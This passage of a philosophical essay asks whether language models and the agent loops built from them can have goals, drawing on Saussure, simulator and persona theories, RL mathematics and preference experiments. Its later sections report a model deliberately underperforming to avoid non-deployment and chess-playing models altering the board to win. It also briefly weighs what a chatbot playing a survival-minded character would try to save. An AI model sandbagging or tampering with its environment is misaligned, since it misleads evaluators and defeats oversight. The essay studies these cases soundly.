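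Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model that relies on notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and writes instructions to himself. The comparison helps their opponents more than it helps them, because Leonard spends the whole film hunting for his wife's killer, and viewers don't conclude from his memory problems that he has no goal. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that Leonard is alive, but that reply makes the notes irrelevant.

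They concede that models can comfortably count as agents on the rival view, which explains minds as processing information about the world. They do not think a lack of agency makes models harmless, and they criticise sceptics who attribute most of the danger to people's exaggerated ideas about the machines.

Cappelen and Dever maintain that things can matter to ChatGPT. Since it wants to answer questions, they argue, its life would go worse if somebody deleted it or trained it on misinformation. One objection is that nothing changes for the model when it gives a bad answer. They reply that a person's life can go better or worse after her death, as her projects succeed or fail, and nothing changes for her either. But she cared about the projects while she was alive, and the objector doubts that ChatGPT ever cares. They add that ChatGPT can recognise and apologise for its failures, but training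 would produce apologies whether or not the model felt any regret. Training would also produce the list of wants they got by asking Claude, whether or not Claude has those wants.

They also consider the worry that the interests of billions of copies of a program could outweigh all human interests. They suggest that a model's wellbeing might count for so little that almost nothing that happened to it could justify harming a person. In that case, models would have goals that matter to them, though not very much.

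### Whether goals require consciousness

Three of the four accounts clearly don't require consciousness. Feedback, a history of selection and a useful pattern of prediction can all exist in something that feels nothing. List argues that even free will doesn't require consciousness. The zombie of a familiar thought experiment behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. It would still have goals, options and control over its actions, which are his three conditions for free will. List grants that some philosophers think agency depends on consciousness, but he prefers not to build one disputed idea into the definition of another.

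The fourth account requires that something matter to the system, but this does not have to involve consciousness. Barandiaran and Almendros count a bacterium as an agent, and few people think that bacteria are conscious. For them, sugar matters to the bacterium in the sense that the bacterium falls apart without it. Consciousness becomes necessary only if mattering has to involve feeling, as it does when Searle describes thirst as a conscious feeling that includes a desire to drink. On that version, whether a machine has goals depends on whether it can feel, and tests of its behaviour alone cannot settle the question. That version also rules out the bacterium, which was the best example of a system with a goal that nobody had assigned.

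### Six systems

Here is how the four accounts apply to a language and to five other systems that people sometimes describe as wanting things.

| System | Corrects for disturbances | Has a function from selection, learning or design | Easier to predict as an agent | Something matters to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Only through its speakers | Its words do | No | No |
| A market | Yes, through its traders | Only if somebody designed it | No | No |
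| Natural selection | It adapts, but towards no fixed outcome | No, it is a source of functions | Sometimes, as shorthand | No |
| A thermostat | Yes, within a narrow range | Yes, from its makers | Barely | No |
| A chess program | Yes, against any opponent | Yes, from design or training | Yes, though List disagrees | No |
| A company | Yes | Yes, from its founders and from competition | Yes | Perhaps |

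English used to distinguish "thou", for one person, from "ye" and "you", for several. After "thou" fell out of use, many speakers restored the distinction by saying "y'all", "youse" or "you guys". English can seem to correct itself in such cases because its speakers are trying to make clear whom they are talking to. Nothing else in English responds to the missing word, and standard written English has had no replacement for centuries. The functions in the next column belong to particular words and constructions, such as Millikan's "rain", which survive because they are useful or easy to learn. If such a function is enough for a goal, then English contains thousands of tiny goals, but they don't add up to a goal of English as a whole.

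A market is a better candidate. When a frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price goes up, some people switch to tea, farmers elsewhere plant more, and the shortage ends. This is a systemic tendency, because nobody has to intend it. It also corrects a disturbance, so on the feedback account a systemic tendency can also be a goal. The market has no goal on the intentional stance, because we can predict the price from supply and demand without assuming that the market wants anything.

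Natural selection passes a version of Kenton and colleagues' test. If the snow disappears and white fur no longer hides an animal, its descendants will tend to become darker. But selection stores no target colour and does not return a population to one, and it can lead to a species' extinction as readily as to its survival. Biologists often get useful answers by asking what Mother Nature was trying to achieve with a feature, but most of them don't mean the question literally.

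Companies are the strongest case in the table that isn't an organism. List notes that economists routinely treat firms as agents that maximise profit, and he thinks that well-organised groups meet his conditions for free will. A company can replace every employee over forty years and still be trying to sell the same biscuits, which is a reason to doubt that it merely carries out the goals of the people in it. It also needs income to survive, which gives it something like the bacterium's interest in sugar, although Barandiaran and Almendros might reasonably answer that the staff, not the company, keep it going.

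### What premise 2 can claim

Farrell is right about English on three of the accounts. He is wrong on the account based on selection, but the error does not damage his argument. But the table does not support the general form of premise 2, that no system of signs can have goals. English lacks goals because no part of it registers an outcome and chooses words to bring it about. The absence of such a part does not follow from English being made of signs, so another system of signs might have one.

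Cappelen and Dever criticize the argument that because a model is a text predictor, it is just a text predictor. Michael Jordan, for example, is a basketball player, but he isn't just that. The same mistake is easy to make with Premise 2, because a system of signs could also have a part that steers towards an outcome.

Saussure's favourite comparison for a language was a game of chess. The value of a piece depends on the other pieces on the board, as the value of a word depends on the other words in the language. He thought the comparison failed only in that a chess player intends his moves, while a language premeditates nothing. Saussure had therefore already said something close to Farrell's remark about English. But a chess program uses the same board and pieces, and it searches for moves that lead to checkmate. A defender of premise 2 can reasonably insist that the program is a machine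 that uses a system of signs, not a system of signs itself. This distinction saves the premise, but the premise then applies to transformers only if a transformer is like the chess set and not like the program.

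## Model and modelled: whether a transformer is only a model of language

Farrell moves from languages to transformers in a single step, by claiming that exactly the same is true of both. The step depends on premise 3, that a transformer is a mathematical model of a language, and premise 4, that if a language has no goals, neither does a model of it. Engineers use the name "language model" in a narrow sense that implies very little about what the programs can do, so the familiar name makes premise 3 look more obvious than it is.

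### What a language model is a model of

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of symbols, which weights each string by how likely it is to occur in a particular language. One of its examples is a language with a single letter, in which the empty string has a probability of 1/2, "a" has 1/4, "aa" has 1/8, and so on. Nobody would attribute goals to this model. But the definition doesn't limit what can produce the probabilities. A committee of novelists who voted on how likely each next word was would also implement a language model, and the novelists would have goals. So the fact that a transformer outputs probabilities doesn't rule out much about what happens inside it.

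Farrell makes the richer claim that the transformer has captured the system of signs. Pete Wolfendale had the same thought about word embeddings. In *Computation and its Connotations*, he recalls that about ten years earlier they struck him as the clearest vindication of Saussure anyone had produced.

There is good evidence that today's networks capture much of the system, although finding it takes some care. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) explains why linguists can't just compare the probabilities of whole sentences. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times likelier because its words are more common. Researchers therefore compare single words in the same position. After "The keys to the cabinet",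 a model that has learned how English verbs agree should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though "cabinet" is singular and closer to the verb. GPT-2 gives the right verb the higher probability in all but a few such sentences, while people produce the right one about 85% of the time. The model's probabilities reflect grammar along with everything else that makes one sentence likelier than another, including which animals people like to write about.

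Some linguists are unimpressed by neural networks because they think a network could learn to approximate anything. Futrell and Mahowald reject this view as short-sighted. They compare the networks, as the view sees them, to Ptolemy's epicycles, the added circles that could reproduce any planet's path and so did not explain why planets move. If the view is right, though, it is a problem for Farrell. A design that can fit any pattern is not confined to the patterns of a language, so the limits of languages would be a poor guide to the limits of the design.

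Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, denies that language models model a system of signs. He follows Witold Mańczak, a Polish linguist who found it absurd that colleagues claimed to study an intangible system when they were studying texts. For Mańczak, a language is the totality of what people say and write, and the main force that shapes it is how often they use its parts. The Latin verb *ambulare*, to walk, wore down to *aller* in French because people used it so often, while the rarer riding term *ambler* kept more of its old shape. Mańczak complained that Saussure's *Course* never mentions frequency of use in its three hundred pages.

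Mańczak also thought that linguists should test an analysis by building sentences with it, as chemists confirmed what water is made of by making some. Borchmann argues that Mańczak's own analysis has now passed this test, through language models. Pretraining pushes a network to match how often each token follows a given context, and the network then produces fluent text. Borchmann concludes that the models are imperfect tools because they "*only* model language".

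If Borchmann is right, premise 1 is false, and this damages Farrell's argument. The totality of texts, unlike a system of signs, is full of people's purposes, as in letters of complaint, ransom notes and assembly instructions. The totality itself has no goals, but a program that learns to continue any of these texts has to take account of what the text's writer wanted. Mańczak's definition is only one way to use the word "language", and Borchmann admits that real training collections are an unrepresentative sample of what people say and write. Still, they are samples of *parole*, and the network learns whatever it learns about *langue* from them.

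Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, object to both answers. Like Barandiaran and Almendros, they explain minds by the activity of living bodies. They accuse engineers of assuming that a language is complete and stable, and that a large enough dataset can contain everything essential about it. In their view, language is something people do together, including their gestures, their pauses and what they leave unsaid. For example, two strangers who discuss the weather in a lift are mostly managing the awkwardness of the situation, and a transcript would capture very little of that.

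If they are right, premise 3 is false because there is nothing of the right kind to model. They also deny that models have any linguistic agency, since a model has no body, takes no part in a shared activity and has nothing at stake, so they don't side with people who fear AI. They compare a model to the clay in a sculptor's hands, which nobody would call a collaborator. These claims are about the program and how people use it, so they would need defending even if everyone agreed about language. One of them, that models lose track of a conversation, is also dated. Birhane and McGann illustrate it with a ChatGPT exchange from April 2023.

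They also remark that an Airbus tells us nothing important about how hummingbirds fly. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to learn about people by studying language models. But an Airbus does fly, so if pursuing a goal is like flying, a machine could do it by means that have nothing in common with ours.

### Storms and sums

Farrell restates premise 4 elsewhere in his review, writing that models cannot become purposively intelligent, any more than the language systems "that they imperfectly model" can. This fails as a general principle about models, because models often have properties that the things they model lack. English cannot add 17 and 25 or answer a letter, but a language model that learned from English text can do both. So Farrell needs a further reason to think that goals, unlike arithmetic, cannot appear in the model when they are missing from the language.

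In 1980 John Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. The usual reply is that simulating some things also means doing them. If a computer simulates somebody adding 17 and 25, it gets 42, and it is hard to name anything real addition has that the simulated addition lacks. Weatherby seems to agree, at least about computation. Farrell quotes him as saying that computers don't "understand" computation either, "But they do it, as Turing proved."

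The storm example can't support premise 4 as it stands. It shows that a simulation can lack something its target has, whereas premise 4 claims that a model cannot have something its target lacks. The example becomes relevant only if the network is simulating something that does have goals, such as the people who wrote its training text. Then it matters whether simulated goal pursuit is more like simulated rain, which isn't wet, or simulated addition, which is still addition.

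Having a goal, in the functional sense, is like addition, in that simulating it amounts to doing it. Anything whose behaviour adjusts in the right way has a goal in this sense, whatever it is made of. A program that simulates a chess player and checkmates its opponent has really won. If someone connects a simulated thermostat to a real heater, the program is a thermostat, and many thermostats on sale are programs of this kind. A simulated storm connected to a sprinkler could also get someone wet, but the sprinkler would do the wetting. The heater likewise does the heating, but a thermostat's whole job is to switch the heater on and off at the right times, and the program does that.

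In the full sense of "goal", which requires a system to want or care about the outcome, Searle's comparison with simulated rain, which gets nothing wet, is more plausible. A simulated bacterium doesn't starve. If wanting depends on metabolism or feeling, a system that copies the behaviour of a person who wants coffee doesn't thereby want anything. A philosopher who thinks that wanting consists in how a system's states influence one another and its behaviour will answer that wanting is like addition, where to simulate it is to do it. Searle's example is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who already has a view about what goals are.

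### Predicting people who want things

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models simulate goal pursuit in some contexts because it helps them predict text. People write to achieve things, so their beliefs, desires and intentions influence which word comes next. Andreas imagines a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so to continue the sentence a model has to infer what else a person who believed it would believe, rather than rely on common opinion.

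Andreas demonstrated the principle with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each article listed ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network, of an older type than the transformer, on 10,000 of these articles and then had it write its own. 31% of the new articles fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third, so the network kept the viewpoints separate. A simple classifier could tell the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network wrote as that type 89% of the time.

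As Andreas recounts, Radford and colleagues had found something similar in real text in 2017. Their network learned from 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units nevertheless came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. The team could make the network write praise by fixing this unit at its highest value, or complaints by fixing it at its lowest.

These experiments concern beliefs and attitudes more than goals, but they show that a network can infer something about a writer and that the inference can control what the network writes next. A represented goal would have to work the same way. Representing a goal is different from pursuing it, though. If the first half of a letter is by an incompetent blackmailer, the most likely second half is also incompetent, so a model that predicts it will write a less effective ending than a system trying to get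 the money would.

Andreas thinks the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, since it has no consistent view of its tiny world from one article to the next. It can act like one of the authors only when something in its state leads it to imitate that author.

### The simulator and its characters

It can help to distinguish the network from the characters it produces. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compares the network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rock and a person, and the person's goals are not goals of the laws. Similarly, a network will continue a villain's speech as readily as a hero's, and will write a stupid oversight for the villain if the story calls for one. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of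 skill up to its own.

The philosopher David Chalmers, whom the essay quotes, had made a similar suggestion soon after GPT-3 came out. He thought GPT-3 was perhaps like an engine that could drive many different agents, and that we might need to assess those agents, rather than GPT-3 itself, for agency and consciousness.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits them just as well, because it never picked one. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the character it plays. At any point many characters are consistent with the conversation so far,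 and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. They write that the simulator underneath has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions".

They noted that a chatbot could avoid the problem by recording its choice in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models can do this, so a current model may really have been thinking of a pineapple.

This view supports much of Farrell's position, because the part that models language has no goals. But the characters do have goals, and they can have effects outside the text. For example, a character that "wants" a user's money might have access to email. Shanahan and colleagues remark that the difference between acting for oneself and merely playing someone who does then "starts to look a little moot". They also limit their account to base models, which have had only pretraining, and warn that reinforcement learning might break down the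 distinction between the simulator and its characters. The assistants that most people use have had a good deal of reinforcement learning.

### The Assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to those assistants. It proposes that a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, a person who chats with Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the network is writing.

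Researchers usually call such a character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and relaxed with friends can have a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict behaviour.

Some of the evidence comes from inside the networks. Researchers can often find a direction in a network's internal numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, and get more of the trait by pushing the numbers that way. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions taken from early in pretraining still work on the finished assistant. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), emotion is as easy to detect in the internal states of base models as in those of models with further training. Both findings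 fit the idea that post-training selects from what pretraining built. They are weaker evidence that post-training adds nothing, because it could add new directions while the old ones keep working.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models given further training on third-person stories about human characters. The Assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled, even though the stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like.

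In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure how completely personas explain that behaviour. It also asks whether post-training does anything besides refining the Assistant.

Farrell writes that language models don't have personalities, "but compressions of genre", which can support a mixture of role-playing game and choose-your-own-adventure book. Presumably he would count the helpful assistant as a genre too, like the sonnet or the police report. On that view, readers who find a personality in the assistant are mistaking a set of conventions for a person.

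The two descriptions lead to somewhat different expectations. If a model has learned only genres, changing the stories it is trained on should mainly affect the stories it writes, whereas a persona is supposed to carry the same values from one kind of text to another. The story experiment favours personas, because training on fiction changed the Assistant. Farrell could reply that genres come with stock characters, and that a network linking the helpful assistant to the loyal butler is doing what readers of novels have always done. This is reasonable, but it stretches "genre" to cover most of what other people mean by "persona", and whether the butler has goals remains open under either description.

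Farrell is more cautious when he writes with others. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, he, Gopnik and colleagues say that people should not view large models *primarily* as intelligent agents, but as a technology, like print or internet search, for using information that other people have accumulated. This leaves room for models to have goals, since an autopilot is also primarily a technology and can still be said to have them.

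### From matching text to earning reward

In pretraining there is always a right answer, namely the token that somebody actually wrote. Reinforcement learning has no such text to match. The network writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a person or a program gives the answer a score $r(x,y)$, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers often subtract the penalty that Resnik described, for moving away from the model they started with. The quantity to maximise is then

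$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ gives the base model's probabilities and $\pi$ the new ones. $D$ measures how far apart they are, by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the answers the new model gives. The number $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. The best possible distribution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

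where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that nothing does better, one can rearrange the objective as

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. Since $D$ is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, $J$ is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

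Suppose that the base model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, that this answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, and that $\beta$ is 0.2. The exponential for the rewarded answer is $e^5$, or about 148, and for the others it is 1. The new probability of the rewarded answer is

$$\frac{0.01\times 148.4}{0.01\times 148.4+0.99\times 1}\approx 0.60$$

It stops at 60% because going further costs more in penalties than it earns in reward:

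| Model | Chance of the rewarded answer | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Optimum | 60% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Always gives the rewarded answer | 100% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The result depends heavily on $\beta$. The rewarded answer rises to only 2.7% with $\beta = 1$, but to 99.6% with $\beta = 0.1$.

This counts against premise 3. A model of something can be more or less accurate. If people give an answer 1% of the time and a network gives it 60% of the time, the network is a poor model of what people write. Its developers don't mind, because they no longer want it to match what people write. The network isn't an accurate model of some other community's language either, because no community exists that gives the rewarded answer 60% of the time.

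A defender of Farrell can drop the word "model" and still point out that the result is a distribution over strings. Training has only multiplied the old probabilities and rescaled them. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Training can therefore make rare answers common but not make impossible ones possible, which sounds like a stronger bias rather than a goal.

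But anyone who answers letters also has some probability of writing each possible reply to each letter. We could describe a lawyer this way without learning whether she wants to win. To find that out, we would have to look, as with the weighted coin, at how her favoured reply changes with the circumstances.

Suppose a model has to open a door with a hundred buttons, only one of which works. A notice gives the number of the working button, which changes each time. The base model presses each button 1% of the time, regardless of the notice. If the developer rewards it for pressing button 7, with the same $\beta$ of 0.2, it ends up pressing button 7 in 60% of cases, whatever number is on the notice. If the developer instead rewards it for opening the door, it ends up pressing the button given on the notice in 60% of cases. The increase in probability is the same, but the first model has acquired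 a strong bias, while the second has the beginnings of a goal in the functional sense, because it changes which button it presses in order to open the door.

The formula gives the best possible distribution for the prompts used in training, and a real network may approximate it in more than one way. It might learn to use the notice, or it might memorise what to press for each notice it has seen, and only a test with a new notice would reveal the difference. It also need not have learned to care about doors, since a network that had learned only to follow notices would have earned the same reward. The score changes the weights, but nothing in the mathematics requires the network to represent the score, let alone want it. Finding out what a trained network is aiming at, if anything, therefore takes experiments as well as the formula.

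### Which whole is the candidate

A network that answers once and stops cannot correct its mistakes, so developers often run models in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model a task and a list of tools, carries out the commands the model writes, adds the results to its context and calls the model again. Because the context window is limited, the model can also keep notes in a file during long jobs and read them later.

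Suppose somebody asks such a system to repair some software. The model writes a change and a command to run the tests. The program runs them, one fails, and the error message becomes part of the text the model continues. The model then writes a different change. English has no equivalent of this process, in which tests check whether the software works and the model chooses words to make it work.

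Deciding what has the goal is harder. The weights are a file that doesn't change during the job, and other copies may be helping someone else break the same software. A single run of the network produces only one token. The character who is trying to fix the problem lasts longer, but only as long as the text sustains it. The best candidate is the whole loop, including the model, the program that calls it, the tools and the notes, because the loop keeps working on the repair until the tests pass. The repair would probably continue if somebody swapped in a different but equally capable network halfway through and left the notes in place, whereas the original network would have no information about the repair if its notes and context were deleted.

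Shanahan and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they asked what a chatbot would try to save if it were playing a character with an instinct for survival. It might try to save the servers, the process that runs all current conversations, or just the conversation it is having. A saved copy that somebody could restart later might even be enough. People seldom have this problem, since for them survival means keeping one particular body alive.

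They also point out that in AI the word "agent" commonly means any software that observes an environment and acts on it in a closed loop. By that standard the repair system is an agent, and so is a digital thermostat. Shanahan and colleagues require more than this, and say that a dialogue agent acts but doesn't act *for itself*.

Even if premises 3 and 4 are both true of the network, little follows about the loop. A sat-nav can direct a car towards a destination even though the map it contains has none.

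### Whose aims training installs

The defender will say that the model's goals belong to the people who use and build it. Users choose the tasks, developers choose the rewards, and training just installs the developers' aims in a machine. Sometimes this is almost exactly what happens. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a method in which researchers write a constitution by hand for each persona they want, then train the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on text in which it reflects on itself. They did this for 11 personas on each of three small models. If a model then behaves as its constitution describes, it seems natural to credit the people who wrote the constitution.

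The developers do deserve the credit, but the courier in the earlier example had the goal of delivering the parcel even though the customer came up with that goal. So the model can also have the goal in the functional sense, though the defender may be right that only the developers want anything in the full sense.

A bigger problem for this reply is that training doesn't always install what the developers had in mind, and a value nobody intended can't be the developers' aim. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the possibility that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many writers' personas. The Assistant would then inherit those writers' values, and so "may value things we never intended". *Story Imprinting* shows one way this could happen, since a developer could add novels to the training data for their prose and change the Assistant as well.

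The defender can reply that such a value is only a bias, which nobody intended either. But if the defender attributes every intended aim to the person who intended it and calls every unintended one a bias, no machine could count as having a goal, however it behaved. The same reasoning would also rule out goals for most people, whose aims come partly from parents and teachers who intended them and partly from influences that nobody planned. To avoid this, the defender has to leave open whether an unintended tendency is a bias. The model that always presses button 7 has a bias, but a model that finds the right button every time, when nobody meant it to open the door, has something other than a bias.

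Farrell could also retreat to a narrower claim. If he restricts premise 3 to networks that have had only pretraining, and replaces premise 4 with the distinction between a simulator and its characters, he has a good case that the network itself has no goals. But that case would apply only to base models, which few people outside the industry have ever used.

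## Evidence from language models: stable aims or shifting tendencies

We cannot tell from arguments about base models whether the assistants people use have goals. Researchers have looked for evidence in these assistants' stated preferences, their behaviour during tasks and their failures. As in the example of the weighted coin, what an experimenter varies can matter more than how purposeful the behaviour looks.

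### Stated preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) listed 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose the event they would prefer from a pair. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the team asked each question in both orders, usually ten times.

The study tested whether the answers were coherent by looking for circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a car, a car to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three events would produce circular preferences, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The proportion was below 1% for the largest models.

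The team also gave each event a utility, a number for how much the model seems to value it. They allowed the utility to vary randomly around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

in which $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that a model prefers the parrot to a mug 84% of the time and the mug to a parking fine 84% of the time. If the two variances in each comparison add up to one, the formula predicts that it will prefer the parrot to the fine 98% of the time. Predictions of this kind became more accurate as models got larger. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

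Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions inside long software logs. The rankings from GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed. Reversing the options was more revealing, because it can expose a preference for a letter. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. But when the sum was $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models use "always A" to express indifference. Whether or not that is right, GPT-4o stopped favouring "A" when the difference between the options was large enough.

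Coherence is still weaker evidence of a goal than it sounds. A program that always picked the longer description would never show circular preferences, yet it wouldn't want anything. Translation would probably reveal this rule, since it can change which description is longer. A program that picked the description with more pleasant associations would be harder to detect. It would resemble the word embeddings that placed flowers closer to pleasant words than they placed insects. Its ranking would stay the same after translation, typing errors or a change of order, and a utility function would describe it very well.

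Mazeika and colleagues reply that utilities have much more structure than simple biases. They constructed 20 scenarios comparing situations that make a good outcome more or less likely. For example, working hard makes a promotion more likely. The larger models tended to value each situation according to the outcomes it leads to. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the models' values no longer matched the likely outcomes. One would expect this if the models valued hard work as a means to promotion, but a model that had only read a lot of text praising hard work and promotion would give similar answers.

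The models' answers also had no effect on whether the events happened, and a system always scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for an outcome it cannot affect. Swapping the options showed that the models respond to the options' content as well as their letters, but not that they would do anything to bring about the events they favoured.

### Ten American lives

The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked it to make that trade. The team fitted a curve to its choices between different numbers of lives in different countries,

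$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

where $N$ is the number of lives and $X$ the country, and worked out the exchange rate from the curves.

A weak preference can produce a rate like this. Suppose that $a$ is 0.1 for both countries and $b$ is 0.23 higher for Japan. One Japanese life is then worth $e^{0.23/0.1}$, or about ten, American ones. But if the variances again add up to one, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time. The exchange rate is so high because the number of people has little effect on the model's preferences, which is alarming for a different reason. GPT-4o's actual curves may have been steeper, but we can't infer from the rate alone how strongly it favours anyone.

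Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from the response format. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose "no preference" every time. When they removed that option, it ranked the countries again.

Forcing a model to choose doesn't make its answer more genuine. Mazeika and colleagues noted that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright, and post-training could well have taught it to say that all lives are equal. One could argue that forced choices are therefore better evidence of the model's preferences, and the Implicit Association Test relies on similar reasoning. But a person with no favourite number will name one if pressed, and may even name the same one every time.

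Khan and colleagues also tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models reply with a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose residents had answered the same questions (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Having to explain a rating before giving it had a large effect on whether models favoured long-term or short-term thinking (effect size 0.77), but almost none on how they treated deference to authority (0.015).

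The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options and compared whole rankings, which can stay much the same even when many individual answers change. Khan and colleagues studied those changes, mostly in answers about cultural attitudes. People show these effects too, which is why survey designers test for them. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the tests for circular preferences, and they allow that preferences may be stable in narrower cases. Their results are strong evidence against the claim about American lives, but not against the general finding that larger models rank events more coherently. Neither team's experiments could distinguish a bias towards certain answers from a goal, because none of the answers affected anything.

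### Working on an assigned task

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tests models' actions by having them build towers from simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could without knowing the blocks' heights. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10%, so the sensible approach was to measure every block several times before stacking any.

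A poor tower might come from bad measuring or from not bothering, and most earlier measures of goal-directedness do not distinguish the two. Everitt and colleagues therefore tested each skill separately first. They then estimated how well the model would do if it used its skills fully, and calculated

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of skills}-\text{random result}}$$

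A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if another model could do better. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. With five to choose from, a random tower averages 15 cm and the best possible one averages 17.5 cm. A model that measured well enough to average 17.3 cm but averaged 16.5 cm would score $1.5/2.3$, or about 0.65.

The team tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score, but every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but measured each block only once before building its towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

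These experiments come much closer to separating a bias from a goal, because the blocks' heights changed from one trial to the next, so a model that always stacked block A on block B would do no better than chance. In a harder task, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The two best models still used nearly all their ability. In another task, a tower of 15 blocks fell down partway through, and the models that scored well elsewhere were mostly also the most ready to rebuild it. This is a goal in the functional sense, but it has been tested only within a narrow range, since no experiment used more than 15 blocks or changed what the commands did.

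Everitt and colleagues are cautious about interpreting low scores. A model that skips measurements may be trading off the tower against something else, such as a trained habit of keeping answers short, or it may have no stable aim. They measured only goals that they had put in the prompt, so their results do not show whether a model has goals of its own. They suggest, citing Farrell and his colleagues, that language models may not be best understood as agents. They also had to exclude reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Models that complete long software jobs have evidently overcome this problem, so the scores describe an earlier generation.

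*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critical review from the UK AI Security Institute, describes further examples of assigned goals. Researchers told one model that its goal was to advance mathematics, and then that its developers would not deploy it if it got more than half of a set of questions right. It did worse on the questions than without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In another experiment, models playing chess against a very strong program occasionally altered the board position in their own favour, particularly when told that they could not win by normal play.

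In both cases, the models responded to a change in circumstances with a different action that served the same end. A simple bias towards correct answers or legal moves would not explain this. The models got the ends from their instructions but partly worked out the means themselves. If the chess models had a bias towards winning, it differed little from a goal.

### Consistent and scattered failures

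A model with a harmful goal should presumably fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do, by having them attempt the same questions at least 30 times. They split each model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

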